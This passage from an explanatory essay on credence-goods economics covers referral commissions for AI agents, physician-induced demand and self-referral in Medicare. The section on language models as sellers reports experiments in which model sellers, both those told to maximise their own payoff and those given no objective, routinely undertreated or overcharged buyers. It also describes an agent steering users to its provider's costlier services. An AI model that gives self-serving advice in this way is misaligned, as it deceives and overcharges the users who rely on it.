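Mistakes limit this too. Suppose a user who needed the check has a chance r of discovering that the agent's own translation was inadequate, which again costs the company $20. Referring the user pays if the commission, k, is at least 1.60 − 20r. For a birth certificate that the immigration office is certain to reject, r is close to 100 per cent, and the company gains by referring even with no commission. For a contract with a mistranslated clause that matters only if the parties end up in court, r might be 3 per cent, and the company would need a commission of at least $1.

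Together, the two conditions give a range of safe commissions. If q and r are both 5 per cent, the company does best by giving honest advice at any commission between $0.60 and $2.60. If users never find out anything, the range shrinks to a single value, $1.60. Better detection therefore makes the exact commission less important. Dulleck and Kerschbamer have a similar result for sellers who are liable and whose work customers can verify. The margin on the expensive treatment no longer has to equal the margin on the cheap one, as long as it is no higher.

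A flat fee can produce stronger under-referral. Suppose users pay a monthly subscription and the company covers the bills for outside tools. A human check costs the company $10.10 and the agent's own work costs $0.50, so the company saves $9.60 by not referring. It will refer a user who needs the check only if the chance of being caught is at least 48 per cent. Doctors who receive a fixed sum per patient have a similar incentive to provide less. Dulleck and Kerschbamer argue that a fixed price leads a health plan to provide the cheapest sufficient care, but this depends on liability, without which the plan may provide cheaper care that is not sufficient.

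The company may also steer users to a worse service when they do need outside help. Suppose it owns a checking service that charges $10 a job and makes $4 in profit, and a rival does better work at the same price but pays no commission. The company earns $4 if it recommends its own service and loses 10 cents if it recommends the rival. A user who never sees the rival's work is unlikely to find out that it would have been better.

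*Doing Less for More* (Xu, Lim and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that customers see a seller only once. In its model, the same dishonest seller may recommend the expensive treatment for a small problem and the cheap one for a big problem. Customers readily accept the cheap treatment, then return for the expensive one when it fails. This happens when returning is easier than finding someone new. Returning to an AI agent that already has the user's files and instructions is very easy, so a company could profit from a weak first attempt followed by a paid upgrade.

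Xu and colleagues also found that customers can be worse off in a market with more honest sellers, because customers become more willing to accept advice. This gives the remaining dishonest sellers more opportunity to deceive them.

### Language models as sellers

Two experimental papers tested language models in this kind of market, with the costs and values given above. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Newer versions have since replaced both models.

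Each simulated market had four sellers and four buyers. The instructions called them "Player A" and "Player B" and avoided words such as "fraud". The researchers told some sellers to maximize their own payoff, some to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, and some to maximize the total payoff of both. They gave the other sellers no objective. Some markets had no rules, some had verifiability and some had liability.

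In one-off markets, with 40 simulations for each combination of rule and objective, Claude buyers always went to a seller when there was liability and never did otherwise. Sellers told to maximize their own payoff gave the cheap treatment and charged the high price whenever the rules allowed it, and sellers given no objective also tended to cheat. Sellers told to be fair or to maximize the total payoff mostly treated buyers honestly when there were no rules. But under verifiability, the sellers told to be fair undertreated half of the buyers with big problems. Under liability, the sellers told to maximize the total payoff overcharged 92 per cent of the time, which is consistent with their instructions because overcharging doesn't change the total.

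Erlei and Meub ran 50 one-off markets for each combination. GPT-5.1 sellers with a selfish objective or no objective also cheated when they could, and the other two kinds were mostly honest. GPT-5.1 buyers were less cautious than Claude buyers. Even without liability, nearly all of them went to the total-payoff sellers, who charged very little, and under verifiability they also went to the sellers with no objective. Erlei and Meub then ran 15 markets of 16 rounds for each combination, without the liability rule. Most buyers soon took part as prices fell, but the selfish sellers and those with no objective kept cheating. The table shows the results for markets where buyers couldn't recognize sellers from one round to the next. The human figures come from an earlier laboratory experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter.

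| Seller | Undertreatment, no rules | Undertreatment, verifiability | Overtreatment, no rules | Overtreatment, verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 73% | 53% | 8% | 13% |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 99.8% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 0.2% | 26% | 39% |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 6% | 3% | 9% | 7% |

The rows for sellers given no objective are the most worrying, because nobody had told these models to be selfish. They did receive a prompt to play a participant and find a strategy, which may have encouraged them to treat the exercise as a game to win. Commercial assistants usually work under very different instructions. But with one sentence about the objective, the models went from undertreating nearly always to almost never, so a company's choice of instructions could matter a lot.

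The theory predicts the effects of liability well. In both papers, liability brought every AI buyer into the market, and sellers who could still overcharge usually did. Selfish sellers also chose the treatment that earned them more. In the 16-round markets with verifiability, the sellers with no objective who attracted buyers charged about 2.7 for the cheap treatment and 5.5 for the expensive one. The expensive treatment cost them 6 to provide, so they lost money whenever they gave it.

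Verifiability did much less than the theory predicts. Among AI sellers with no objective, it reduced the market's efficiency from 47 to 9 per cent of the possible gains, whereas among humans it raised efficiency from 13 to 34 per cent. The AI buyers looked at how high the prices were, not at what the margins implied. In the one-off GPT-5.1 markets, they all bought from sellers charging around 4 and 7, prices that favour undertreatment, and avoided sellers charging around 5 and 9, where the margins are equal.

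Those buyers were right to stay away, because equal margins didn't make the sellers honest. Erlei found the same when Claude sold to human buyers for real money. After seeing records of 300 human decisions, Claude set prices of 4 and 8, which give equal margins, and attracted about as many buyers as human sellers did. It then gave every buyer the cheap treatment, although it earned nothing extra by doing so. Equal margins remove the reward for bad advice, but they don't give a model told to care only about its own payoff any reason to give good advice.

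Erlei also let human sellers hand their decisions to Claude and choose its objective. Most delegated, and more of them chose a fairness or total-payoff objective than a selfish one. When buyers could see the objective and there were no other rules, the share choosing a selfish AI seller fell from 53 to 11 per cent. Buyers could rely on what they saw because the experimenter guaranteed it, but there is no such guarantee when a company describes its own agent's objective.

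Neither paper gives much direct evidence about over-referral. The selfish GPT-5.1 sellers never overtreated anyone, but they had set prices that made undertreatment the profitable choice. Most of the overtreatment came from sellers told to be fair, probably because the expensive treatment leaves buyer and seller with more equal payoffs. A commission makes the expensive option the profitable one, but no seller in either experiment received one.

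## Do doctors provide more care when they earn more from it?

Hospital records show which operations took place, but not which of them a fully informed patient would have declined. Economists therefore have to estimate how much demand doctors induce indirectly, by looking at how treatment changes when doctors' incomes change or when the patient knows more than usual.

### The trouble with counting surgeons

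Places with more surgeons per person also have more operations per person. Inducement would produce this pattern, because surgeons who are short of patients have a reason to recommend more surgery. But surgeons may also choose to work where people are sicker, better insured or keener on surgery, which would produce the same pattern. Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that the data fit both explanations and more of the same data won't distinguish between them.

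Fuchs tried to avoid the problem in his 1978 study by using two-stage least squares. The first stage predicts the number of surgeons in each area from features that attract surgeons but shouldn't affect anyone's need for an operation. The second stage compares the number of operations with the predicted number of surgeons instead of the real one. If the features are well chosen, high demand for surgery can't cause a high prediction. Fuchs estimated that 10 per cent more surgeons per head led to about 3 per cent more operations.

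Good features are hard to find. Fuchs and later researchers used features such as how urban an area was and its residents' income. *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Section Delivery* (Gruber and Owings, 1994) objects that richer or more urban areas may also have different insurance, which affects how much surgery patients want.

Dranove and Wehner (1994), in *Physician-Induced Demand for Childbirths*, tried the two-stage method on childbirth, for which doctors can hardly create demand. An obstetrician can talk a woman into a caesarean, but usually not into having a baby. The method still produced "evidence" that obstetricians induce demand for births. Dranove and Wehner give two likely reasons: the first stage didn't properly separate the supply of doctors from the demand for them, and the second didn't deal adequately with women who cross into another area to give birth.

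This means the method can indicate inducement where there is almost none. Fuchs's 3 per cent is therefore a poor guide to the real figure, though surgeons may still induce some demand.

### Fewer births, more caesareans

Researchers then looked for events that changed doctors' incomes but were unrelated to their patients' health. Gruber and Owings used the fall in the American birth rate, from 1.84 births per 100 people in 1970 to 1.59 in 1982. Obstetricians earned roughly half their income from obstetrics, so fewer births reduced their earnings. They could recover some of the loss by performing more caesareans, which in the late 1970s paid about 40 per cent more than vaginal deliveries and often took less time.

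Births fell much further in some states than in others. Gruber and Owings used more than 250,000 births from a national hospital survey to check whether caesareans rose fastest where births fell most. They controlled for the mother's age, any previous caesarean, the type of hospital, lasting differences between states and the national trend. A 10 per cent fall in the birth rate was associated with a rise of 0.97 percentage points in the caesarean rate. The relationship was just as strong in periods when births were rising again.

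The results changed little when state figures for birth weight, newborn deaths and birth order were added to test whether the remaining births were riskier. Adding the diagnoses that doctors recorded for each mother also made little difference. But doctors diagnosed distress in the mother or baby more often where births had fallen. Either pregnancies had become more dangerous or doctors were recording reasons for operations they had other motives to perform. In the second case, medical records are a weak check on whether an operation was needed.

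The effect was also larger where doctors were more likely to be paid the extra fee. For each 10 per cent fall in births, the caesarean rate rose by 1.15 percentage points among privately insured mothers and 0.65 points among uninsured mothers, who often couldn't pay it. The difference is statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis.

A 10 per cent fall in births cost an obstetrician about 5 per cent of income, and the extra caesareans recovered only about 0.5 per cent of income. Gruber and Owings calculate that falling births explain only 16 per cent of the growth in first caesareans over the period, or 32 per cent if the growing number of obstetricians also counts as financial pressure.

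### What happened when Medicare changed its fees

In 1987 Congress cut Medicare's fees for several procedures it considered overpriced, including coronary bypass surgery. Health economist Winnie Yip studied 232 surgeons in New York and Washington State in 1987 and 1989. According to the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research's *Doctors sometimes compensate for Medicare fee cuts by increasing volume*, the surgeons who lost the most income performed more bypasses, and more of the costlier kind, and recovered about 70 per cent of the loss.

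The surgeons operated more on privately insured patients as well as on Medicare patients. This matters because a lower Medicare fee can make treatment cheaper for Medicare patients, who might then ask for more of it, but it gave privately insured patients no such reason to ask for more.

Bypass surgeons were unusually exposed to the Medicare fee cut. Healthcare Economist's *Effect of decreasing Medicare reimbursement rates on CABG surgeries* (2010) quotes Yip's figures that bypasses made up 41 per cent of the average surgeon's practice and that Medicare covered 51 per cent of them, so the cut affected about a fifth of the surgeon's work. Doctors whose work was less affected would probably respond less. Some of the shift towards costlier bypasses may also have come from surgeons billing for costlier operations than they performed, which would be overcharging rather than overtreatment.

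Clemens and Gottlieb (2014), in *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?*, found that doctors responded in the opposite way. Medicare adjusts its fees for local costs such as rent and wages. In 1997 it merged 210 fee areas into 89, with one adjustment for each new area. Fees mostly rose for rural doctors and fell for urban doctors, usually by a per cent or two, for reasons unrelated to their patients. Clemens and Gottlieb followed a 5 per cent sample of Medicare patients from 1993 to 2005. Before the merger, care was not growing faster in the areas where fees later rose.

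Where fees rose by 2 per cent, care rose by about 3 per cent over several years. Patients received about the same number of services, but more intensive ones. The long-run estimate is imprecise, so the true effect could be much smaller.

So a fee cut led Yip's surgeons to provide more care, while lower fees went with less care after the merger. The inducement model allows for both. The bypass cut markedly reduced some surgeons' incomes, creating a strong income effect, whereas the merger changed most doctors' fees only slightly. Another reason, Clemens and Gottlieb suggest, is that a higher fee makes it worth buying equipment, and once a practice owns the equipment, each extra test costs it very little.

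These explanations don't settle the question. The economist Thomas Rice studied a similar merger of fee areas in Colorado, where Gruber and Owings report that a 10 per cent fee cut increased the intensity of medical services by 6.1 per cent and of surgery by 2.7 per cent. By contrast, *Physicians’ financial incentives and treatment choices in heart attack management* (Coey, 2015) found that doctors used invasive heart-attack treatments more often when private insurance plans paid them more for those treatments, even after allowing for the patient's diagnosis and differences between providers.

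### When the patient is a doctor

None of these studies can show what an informed patient would have chosen. Johnson and Rehavi (2016), in *Physicians Treating Physicians*, came closer by studying informed patients. They matched California's birth records for 1996 to 2005 with the state's register of licensed doctors to identify 3,286 first-time mothers who were doctors, and compared them with about 579,000 other first-time mothers from families with at least one college-educated parent.

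The hospitals also differed in what they rewarded. Most earned more from a caesarean, and so did the obstetrician. But about 15 per cent of the births took place in hospitals owned by a health maintenance organization (HMO), an insurer that runs its own hospitals and there pays nearly all its doctors a salary. A caesarean costs such an insurer money. These are the caesarean rates before any adjustment:

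| Mother | Most hospitals | HMO-owned hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 27.4% | 31.0% |
| Not a doctor | 29.1% | 26.1% |

In ordinary hospitals, mothers who were doctors were about 2 percentage points (7 per cent) less likely to have a caesarean than other mothers, after adjustment for age, education, medical risks and other differences. For other mothers, the rate was almost 5 points lower in the HMO's hospitals than elsewhere. For doctors, the adjusted rate was about the same in both kinds of hospital, but that estimate is rough because only 520 doctors gave birth in the HMO's hospitals.

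This design comes closest to the narrow definition of inducement. It uses mothers who are doctors as a stand-in for informed patients and estimates the extra care by comparing their treatment with that of other mothers. The gap between the two groups changed direction when the financial incentive did, as the theory predicts. A simple difference in character between doctors and other mothers could explain a gap, but not this reversal.

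Knowledge of childbirth in particular seems to explain why mothers who were doctors had fewer caesareans. In Texas, where Johnson and Rehavi could see the mothers' specialties, doctors in the most relevant fields had a caesarean rate about 4 percentage points below that of other mothers. The rate for doctors in less relevant fields was only slightly below that of other mothers.

In ordinary hospitals, the doctors and their babies also had fewer complications, and the mothers' infection rate was about 1.2 percentage points lower. In the HMO's hospitals, mothers who weren't doctors had serious tears and heavy bleeding more often than similar mothers elsewhere. An incentive to do less may therefore have led to undertreatment, though some women would accept those risks to avoid major surgery.

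### What the sceptics say

Any business supplies more of what pays better. If a surgeon starts working on Saturdays because the fee has risen, patients who were waiting get operations they already wanted. Johnson and Rehavi acknowledge, citing McGuire, that treatment can rise with fees even if patients know as much as their doctors. This could explain both Clemens and Gottlieb's result and Coey's. It is much less likely to explain Gruber and Owings's, which didn't depend on a rise in the fee for a caesarean. Obstetricians with fewer patients also had more time to wait out a long labour, which should have led to fewer caesareans.

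Defensive medicine is another possible explanation. Doctors may operate because they fear a lawsuit if they don't, and obstetricians might think a fellow doctor is less likely to sue. But Johnson and Rehavi found a slightly larger gap in Texas, where the law was more favourable to obstetricians, than in California. For fear of lawsuits to explain the gap, obstetricians would also have to believe that the risk depended on the mother's medical specialty. Johnson and Rehavi add that most studies find malpractice risk has little effect on caesarean rates. Gruber and Owings answer the defensive-medicine objection less well, because their method removes national trends and lasting differences between states, but not a fear of lawsuits that happened to grow fastest where births were falling.

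A third possibility is that doctors honestly disagree about what helps. Guidelines are often vague about when to give up on a slow labour, and a doctor can lean towards surgery without thinking about the fee. Factors other than money also influence doctors. Johnson, Rehavi and colleagues (2016), in *A Doctor Will See You Now*, found that obstetricians were 25 per cent more likely to perform a caesarean on a patient they already knew from earlier care. However, Lefevre (2014), in *Physician induced demand for cesarean sections*, searched more than 1.3 million deliveries for caesareans timed to protect doctors' days off and estimated the effect at close to zero.

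In Texas, mothers who were doctors were 6.5 per cent less likely to have a caesarean than other mothers with the same obstetrician, although this estimate is only marginally significant. Honest disagreement between obstetricians can't easily explain a difference between patients of the same obstetrician. But the obstetrician may sincerely give every mother the same advice, and only the doctors may know enough to refuse it. The extra caesareans would then count as induced under Fuchs's standard, because an informed patient would decline them, but not under McGuire's, which depends on what the obstetrician believes.

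Finally, differences in what patients want don't seem to explain why doctors had fewer caesareans. A doctor who loses income while away from work might prefer the quicker recovery from a vaginal birth, but self-employed women face a similar loss and had caesarean rates like those of other educated women. Doctors were also more likely than other mothers to have an epidural or an induced labour, so they weren't avoiding medical intervention in general. In ordinary hospitals, the whole difference came from caesareans decided on after labour had begun, among women who had all set out to give birth without one.

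Johnson and Rehavi can't entirely rule out professional courtesy, in which an obstetrician takes more care when the patient is a fellow doctor. They also can't fully separate the obstetrician's incentives from the hospital's, because both earn more from a caesarean.

### How large is the effect?

Johnson and Rehavi conclude that about 10 per cent of caesareans are overuse. They assume that the rate among mothers who are doctors is the right one, and the estimate applies most directly to educated first-time mothers in two states. They calculate that the extra caesareans add only about 1 per cent to obstetricians' incomes, so a small reward can accompany a noticeable change in treatment.

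No single estimate applies to all of medicine. Estimates of how much lost income doctors recover range from about 10 per cent for the obstetricians to 70 per cent for the bypass surgeons, but after the 1997 merger, lower fees were associated with less care. The main estimates use American data from 1970 to 2007, and payment methods have changed since.

The variation between services follows a clearer pattern. Clemens and Gottlieb's estimates, many of them imprecise, are largest where doctors have the most discretion.

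| Service | Change in use for each 1% rise in fees |
|---|---|
| Relatively elective procedures, such as cataract removal | About 4% |
| Angioplasty (widening a blocked artery) | About 3% |
| Cardiac catheterization (threading a tube into the heart) | About 2% |
| Office visits by heart patients | About 0.75% |
| Cancer treatment and dialysis | Little response |
| Surgery and spinal injections for back pain | No detectable change |

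A broken hip needs repair whatever the fee, and the number of broken hips limits how many repairs surgeons can do. Many more people might benefit a little from cataract surgery, so doctors can recommend it to more patients when the fee rises. This fits the prediction from the commission example that over-referral is concentrated in borderline cases. The results for back pain suggest that doctors hold back when a treatment carries real risk and offers little benefit, but these results are too imprecise to be sure.

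Clemens and Gottlieb couldn't tell whether the extra care helped patients. Among heart patients, deaths within four years fell very slightly as fees rose, though this could easily be chance, and hospital admissions for heart attacks, if anything, went up. Billing records also can't show whether patients were in less pain or could walk further.

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans also became more common where fees rose. Doctors who weren't radiologists provided only 13 per cent of the scans but accounted for most of the increase. Many of them were installing scanners in their own offices at the time, so they could order a scan and also collect the fee for it.

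## What happens when doctors refer patients to businesses they own?

Early researchers compared, at a single point in time, doctors who owned equipment or clinics with doctors who sent patients elsewhere. Later researchers followed doctors before and after they acquired a financial stake. This is stronger evidence because it compares each doctor's behavior with their own earlier behavior.

### The studies that prompted legislation

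Hillman and colleagues (1990) studied private insurance claims for 65,517 episodes of care by 6,419 doctors. The episodes were for cold-like symptoms, pregnancy, low back pain, or difficulty urinating in men. Some doctors used imaging equipment in their own offices, and the others always sent patients to a radiologist. For all four conditions, the doctors with their own equipment obtained images at least four times as often. They also tended to charge more for a similar image, so their average imaging bill per episode was 4.4 to 7.5 times as high.

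A separate analysis that accounted for the doctors' specialties confirmed the results. But the researchers couldn't tell which group used imaging more appropriately. The doctors with equipment may have ordered too many images, or the others too few.

Mitchell and Scott (1992), in *Physician Ownership of Physical Therapy Services*, studied joint ventures in Florida, which are businesses that doctors invest in and can send patients to. The state had required health businesses to name any owners who were health providers and to report their activity for 1989. Patients at doctor-owned therapy centres made 39 to 45 per cent more visits each, and the centres' revenue per patient was 30 to 40 per cent higher. Licensed therapists at the other centres spent about 60 per cent more time on each visit. If the doctor-owned centres had sicker patients, that might explain the extra visits, but it wouldn't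 easily explain the shorter time with a licensed therapist.

Congress restricted self-referral in the 1990s partly because of findings like these, but the law still lets doctors provide many services in their own offices.

Later comparisons of imaging showed smaller but still large differences. In a 2011 meta-analysis of five studies covering nearly 77 million episodes of care, Ramsey Kilani and colleagues found that self-referring doctors ordered imaging 2.48 times as often as doctors who used radiologists, according to Diagnostic Imaging. They attributed 59.7 per cent of the imaging to self-referral. That percentage is 1.48 divided by 2.48, so it is correct only if self-referral caused the entire difference. If the doctors who bought machines were already heavy users of imaging, the true share is lower.

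### What GAO found about scans

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published four reports on self-referral in Medicare. The first, *Medicare* (2012), covers MRI and CT scans from 2004 to 2010.

A Medicare bill doesn't show whether the doctor who ordered a scan profits from it, so GAO had to infer this. It classed a scan as self-referred if the same person ordered and performed it, or if the person who ordered it and the person who performed it had a financial relationship with the same business, such as a group practice. It then identified doctors who hadn't self-referred in 2007 or 2008 but did in 2009 and 2010, after buying or leasing a machine or joining a practice that already self-referred. The table shows the average number of scans each doctor ordered for Medicare patients.

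| Doctors | MRI, 2008 | MRI, 2010 | CT, 2008 | CT, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Began to self-refer in 2009 | 25.1 | 42.0 | 56.3 | 93.9 |
| Did not self-refer | 20.6 | 19.2 | 59.1 | 58.1 |
| Self-referred throughout | 47.0 | 45.4 | 89.6 | 87.3 |

These figures include scans in hospitals, so a doctor who merely moved scans from a hospital to the office wouldn't appear to order more.

Doctors who began to self-refer increased their MRI orders from 25.1 to 42.0 scans each, a rise of 16.9, while orders by doctors who didn't self-refer fell by 1.4 each. The difference in differences is therefore 18.3 scans per doctor. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the new self-referrers would have ordered 23.7 scans each in 2010, so the 42.0 they ordered was 77 per cent more than expected. The same calculation for CT gives 38.6 extra scans per doctor, or 70 per cent.

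The true effect is probably smaller, because some of these doctors had moved to a new practice, where they may have seen more patients or different ones. Among those who stayed in the same practice, MRI referrals rose by 21.0 per cent and CT referrals by 14.4 per cent, while other doctors' referrals fell slightly.

The classification may also exaggerate the effect. A single self-referred scan in a year was enough to classify a doctor as self-referring, so doctors who ordered more scans were more likely to be in that group. A doctor whose practice owned a scanner but who ordered only two scans that year, both at a hospital, would count as not self-referring.

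GAO also compared all doctors who ordered scans in 2010. Self-referring doctors averaged 36.4 MRI referrals, while the others averaged 14.4. Self-referring doctors still ordered more than other doctors in practices of similar size, and did so in both urban and rural areas. Their patients were slightly healthier on average, so sicker patients don't seem to explain the gap.

From these comparisons, GAO estimated that self-referring doctors made over 400,000 more referrals in 2010 than they would have if they had referred at the same rate as other doctors with the same specialty and practice size. The extra referrals were for 143,303 MRI scans and 283,725 CT scans. They cost about $109 million, roughly 2.6 per cent of the $4.2 billion billed for such scans under Medicare's fee schedule for doctors.

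The $109 million could be too low because it leaves out specialties with fewer than 1,000 self-referring doctors. It could also be too high because, unlike the before-and-after comparison, it attributes the whole gap between similar-looking doctors to self-referral, including any gap that existed before the self-referring doctors had a scanner.

### Tissue samples and prostate radiotherapy

GAO's *Medicare* (2013) covers laboratory examination of biopsy tissue. A doctor can send the tissue to an outside laboratory or self-refer, which means using a laboratory in their own practice. Among skin, digestive and urinary specialists who began to self-refer in 2009, the number of specimens sent for examination rose by 14.0 to 58.5 per cent over two years, depending on the specialty. Among those who didn't self-refer, the change ranged from a fall of 0.2 per cent to a rise of 2.8 per cent.

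Much of the difference between self-referring and other doctors came from the number of specimens per biopsy. For men with a raised level of prostate-specific antigen, a possible sign of cancer, self-referring urologists sent an average of 12.5 specimens per biopsy, while other urologists sent 8.5. Self-referring doctors sent more specimens per biopsy for 53 of the 54 diagnoses that GAO checked. GAO estimated that self-referring doctors sent 918,000 extra specimens in 2010, which cost Medicare about $69 million.

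Extra specimens aren't necessarily wasteful, because they may find a cancer that fewer would miss. But the patient agrees to a biopsy without choosing how many specimens it produces. Similarly, someone who gives an AI agent a task usually doesn't choose how many paid calls the agent makes.

Self-referral can also change which treatment a patient receives. GAO's *Medicare* (2013) examined prostate cancer treatment with intensity-modulated radiotherapy (IMRT), which shapes the radiation to spare healthy tissue. IMRT is one of the most expensive treatments for the disease, and experts often consider surgery or implanted radioactive sources equally appropriate, though the three have different side effects.

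Doctors who began to self-refer in 2008 or 2009 sent 37.0 per cent of their patients diagnosed in 2007 for IMRT, and 54.2 per cent of those diagnosed in 2009. Among doctors who didn't self-refer, the share rose from 31.4 to 33.1 per cent. The increase was therefore 15.5 percentage points larger among self-referring doctors (17.2 − 1.7). They also sent fewer patients for surgery and implants. Differences in patients' age, health and location didn't explain the gap between the two groups.

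The economist Jean Mitchell found a similar effect in *Urologists' Use of Intensity-Modulated Radiation Therapy for Prostate Cancer* (2013). Using Medicare claims from 2005 to 2010, Mitchell compared 35 private urology groups that acquired IMRT services with 35 similar groups that didn't. The share of patients treated with IMRT rose from 13.1 to 32.3 per cent in the groups that acquired it, and from 14.3 to 15.6 per cent in the others. After adjusting for other differences, Mitchell found that ownership was associated with an increase of 16.4 percentage points.

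Mitchell also compared 11 of the self-referring groups with urologists at 11 major cancer centres who had no stake in the treatment. IMRT use in the self-referring groups rose from 9.0 to 42.0 per cent, while at the cancer centres it stayed at 8.0 per cent.

NEJM Journal Watch points out that Mitchell didn't assess whether IMRT was appropriate for each patient, or allow for patients who preferred a practice that offered both urology and radiotherapy. The American Society for Radiation Oncology funded the study, and its members can lose business when urologists buy their own equipment. Imaging Technology News (2013) reported that one urologists' association called the data flawed. But GAO used a different method and found an effect of about the same size.

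### Why physical therapy looked different

Most of the growth in physical therapy came from services that were not self-referred. GAO's *Medicare Physical Therapy* (2014) found that self-referred services stayed at about 320 per 1,000 Medicare patients between 2004 and 2010, while other services grew by 41 per cent, from 903 to 1,275. If self-referral were the main cause of growth, self-referred services should have grown more than the others.

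GAO suggests that independent therapists can also create demand. A physical therapist can influence how many sessions a patient has and how long they continue, through the treatment plan that Medicare requires, whereas a radiologist who receives a request for one scan usually can't order another. An independent therapist therefore has some of the same opportunity to sell more as a doctor who owns a therapy business. A paid tool that an AI agent calls could also have this opportunity if it controls how much further work it does and can charge for that work.

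National totals are also a poor guide to how individual doctors behave. Self-referred services can grow because more doctors acquire a stake, even if none of them changes how often they refer, and can stay flat when there are fewer owners but each refers more. The same is true of imaging, where self-referred MRI scans rose by more than 80 per cent over the same period.

GAO therefore also followed individual doctors, as it had for imaging. The table shows how the average number of therapy services they ordered changed between 2008 and 2010.

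| Specialty | Began to self-refer in 2009 | Did not self-refer | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family practice | +33.2% | +13.7% | 19.5 |
| Internal medicine | +29.8% | +12.0% | 17.8 |
| Orthopaedic surgery | +7.3% | +3.6% | 3.7 |

Starting to self-refer was associated with more referrals in all three specialties, even though self-referral didn't drive the national growth. The groups of new self-referrers were fairly small, with 412 to 514 doctors in each specialty.

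Self-referring doctors generally sent more patients to therapy but ordered fewer services for each. In cities, self-referring family doctors referred 43 to 87 per cent more patients than other family doctors with practices of similar size, but each patient received 12 to 28 per cent fewer services. The owners may have referred people with milder problems who needed less treatment. The American Academy of Family Physicians suggested instead that owners know better what their therapists can offer.

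Mitchell and Scott had found the opposite in Florida, where doctor-owned centres had more visits per patient. But they studied separate businesses in one state in 1989, when the rules were looser, and they measured visits rather than billed services.

Both sides could find support in the results. In a statement published by House Ways and Means Committee Democrats, Senator Charles Grassley, who had requested the study, called its findings "less clear" than those of the earlier reports. According to Becker's Spine Review's *GAO Report*, the president of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons said the study confirmed that orthopaedic surgeons use in-office services responsibly. The small effect among orthopaedic surgeons gives that claim some support, but the larger effects in the other two specialties don't.

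### Is ownership more convenient for patients?

Doctors who own equipment argue that it lets them diagnose faster, saves patients a second journey and makes care easier to coordinate. Ohsfeldt, Li and Schneider (2015), in *In-office magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) equipment ownership and MRI volume*, add that a practice can schedule its own scanner more easily and supervise the quality of the scans. They also cite a randomized trial in which patients with low back pain did better with early imaging than with delayed imaging. Doctors without a scanner may therefore order too few scans.

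Convenience could also increase the number of scans patients want, without doctors inducing the demand. A scanner down the hall saves time, so even a fully informed patient might accept a scan that wouldn't have been worth a trip across town.

Convenience could explain most of the extra scans only if patients used it by having the scan on the day of their office visit. GAO reports that the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, found that fewer than a quarter of MRI and CT scans took place on the same day as an office visit. For brain MRI scans, the figure was 8.4 per cent. Harvard Gazette's *Economic motivation could underlie some ordering of imaging tests* (2007) describes earlier research that found a same-day rate below 20 per cent for CT and MRI. Most patients therefore had to make a second trip anyway.

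The same research tested whether self-referring doctors had sicker patients. Gazelle, who led the research, said the gap in imaging grew after adjusting for patients' age and other health conditions.

Faster imaging might also benefit patients by shortening their illnesses. Hughes, Bhargavan and Sunshine tested this with a 5 per cent sample of Medicare patients from 2004 to 2007. In their 2010 paper, which Ohsfeldt and colleagues cite, they found higher costs and only a limited effect on how long an illness lasted.

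These results weaken the convenience argument for advanced scans, but they don't refute it for every service. A plain X-ray is easier to fit into an office visit than an MRI scan. A patient may also value having one practice handle everything, even if it takes two visits.

### Do heavy users buy the machines?

A doctor who expects to order many scans has more reason to buy a scanner. Ohsfeldt and colleagues tried to separate this motive from the effect of ownership by asking orthopaedic practices when they first acquired an MRI machine. Their final sample matched 23 practices that bought one between 2007 and 2009 with 23 that didn't. They compared each doctor's Medicare scans in the year before the purchase with those in the year after, and skipped the year of the purchase in case the practice was clearing a backlog.

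| Practices | MRI scans per 100 Medicare visits, year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought a machine | 1.46 | 1.53 | +0.07 |
| Did not buy one | 0.60 | 0.92 | +0.32 |

The practices that bought machines were already ordering almost two and a half times as many scans as the other practices before the purchase. In a study like Hillman's, which compared owners with non-owners only once, that whole gap would have looked like an effect of ownership. After the purchase, their scanning rose no faster than the other practices', and none of the statistical models showed a significant effect.

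This is the best evidence against the claim that owning a scanner leads doctors to order many more scans, but it comes from a small sample in one specialty. The matching was also rough, since the practices that bought machines were larger and used MRI much more than the practices they were matched with. The American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, whose members benefit from the right to own scanners, supported the survey.

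GAO's imaging data only partly support the idea that doctors who already order many scans are more likely to become owners. In 2008, doctors who were about to start self-referring for MRI ordered 22 per cent more MRI scans than those who weren't (25.1 against 20.6). But doctors who were about to start self-referring for CT ordered slightly fewer CT scans than the others, so heavy use beforehand can't explain why their CT referrals then rose by two-thirds. A doctor may, however, acquire a machine because they expect to need it more.

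Orthopaedic surgeons showed little response in both this study and GAO's study of physical therapy, so they may respond less to ownership than other doctors do. Overall, the before-and-after studies suggest that self-referral increases use in many settings, but by less than the early comparisons implied.

These studies don't show how many of the extra services were unnecessary. GAO says it didn't examine whether the therapy was medically necessary or effective. The prostate studies come closest to showing higher spending without a clear medical benefit, because many of the patients had cheaper options that doctors considered equally appropriate. But a patient might still prefer radiotherapy to avoid an operation.

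### When a hospital or an insurer owns the practice

Many American doctors now work for a hospital or an insurer. Their position is closer to an AI agent's, because the profit from a referral may go only to their employer.

*Hospital Employment of Physicians in Massachusetts Is Associated with Inappropriate Diagnostic Imaging* (Young, Zepeda and colleagues, 2021) looked at whether MRI referrals were appropriate, not just how many there were. The odds that a patient received an inappropriate referral rose by more than 20 per cent after the doctor became a hospital employee. Most patients with inappropriate referrals had the scan at the hospital that employed the doctor.

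Ownership can also change where patients have tests without much change in how many they have. Whaley, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Higher Medicare Spending on Imaging and Lab Services after Primary Care Physician Group Vertical Integration*, studied primary care doctors whose practices joined hospital groups. For every 1,000 patients, the number of imaging tests in hospitals rose by about 26 a month, while the number elsewhere fell by about 25. Medicare often pays more for the same test in a hospital, so its spending rose.

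The agent did something similar when it sent the birth certificate to the provider's own translator instead of a cheaper one. An auditor would have to check which service the agent chose and what the alternatives cost, because counting the translations it ordered wouldn't reveal the problem.

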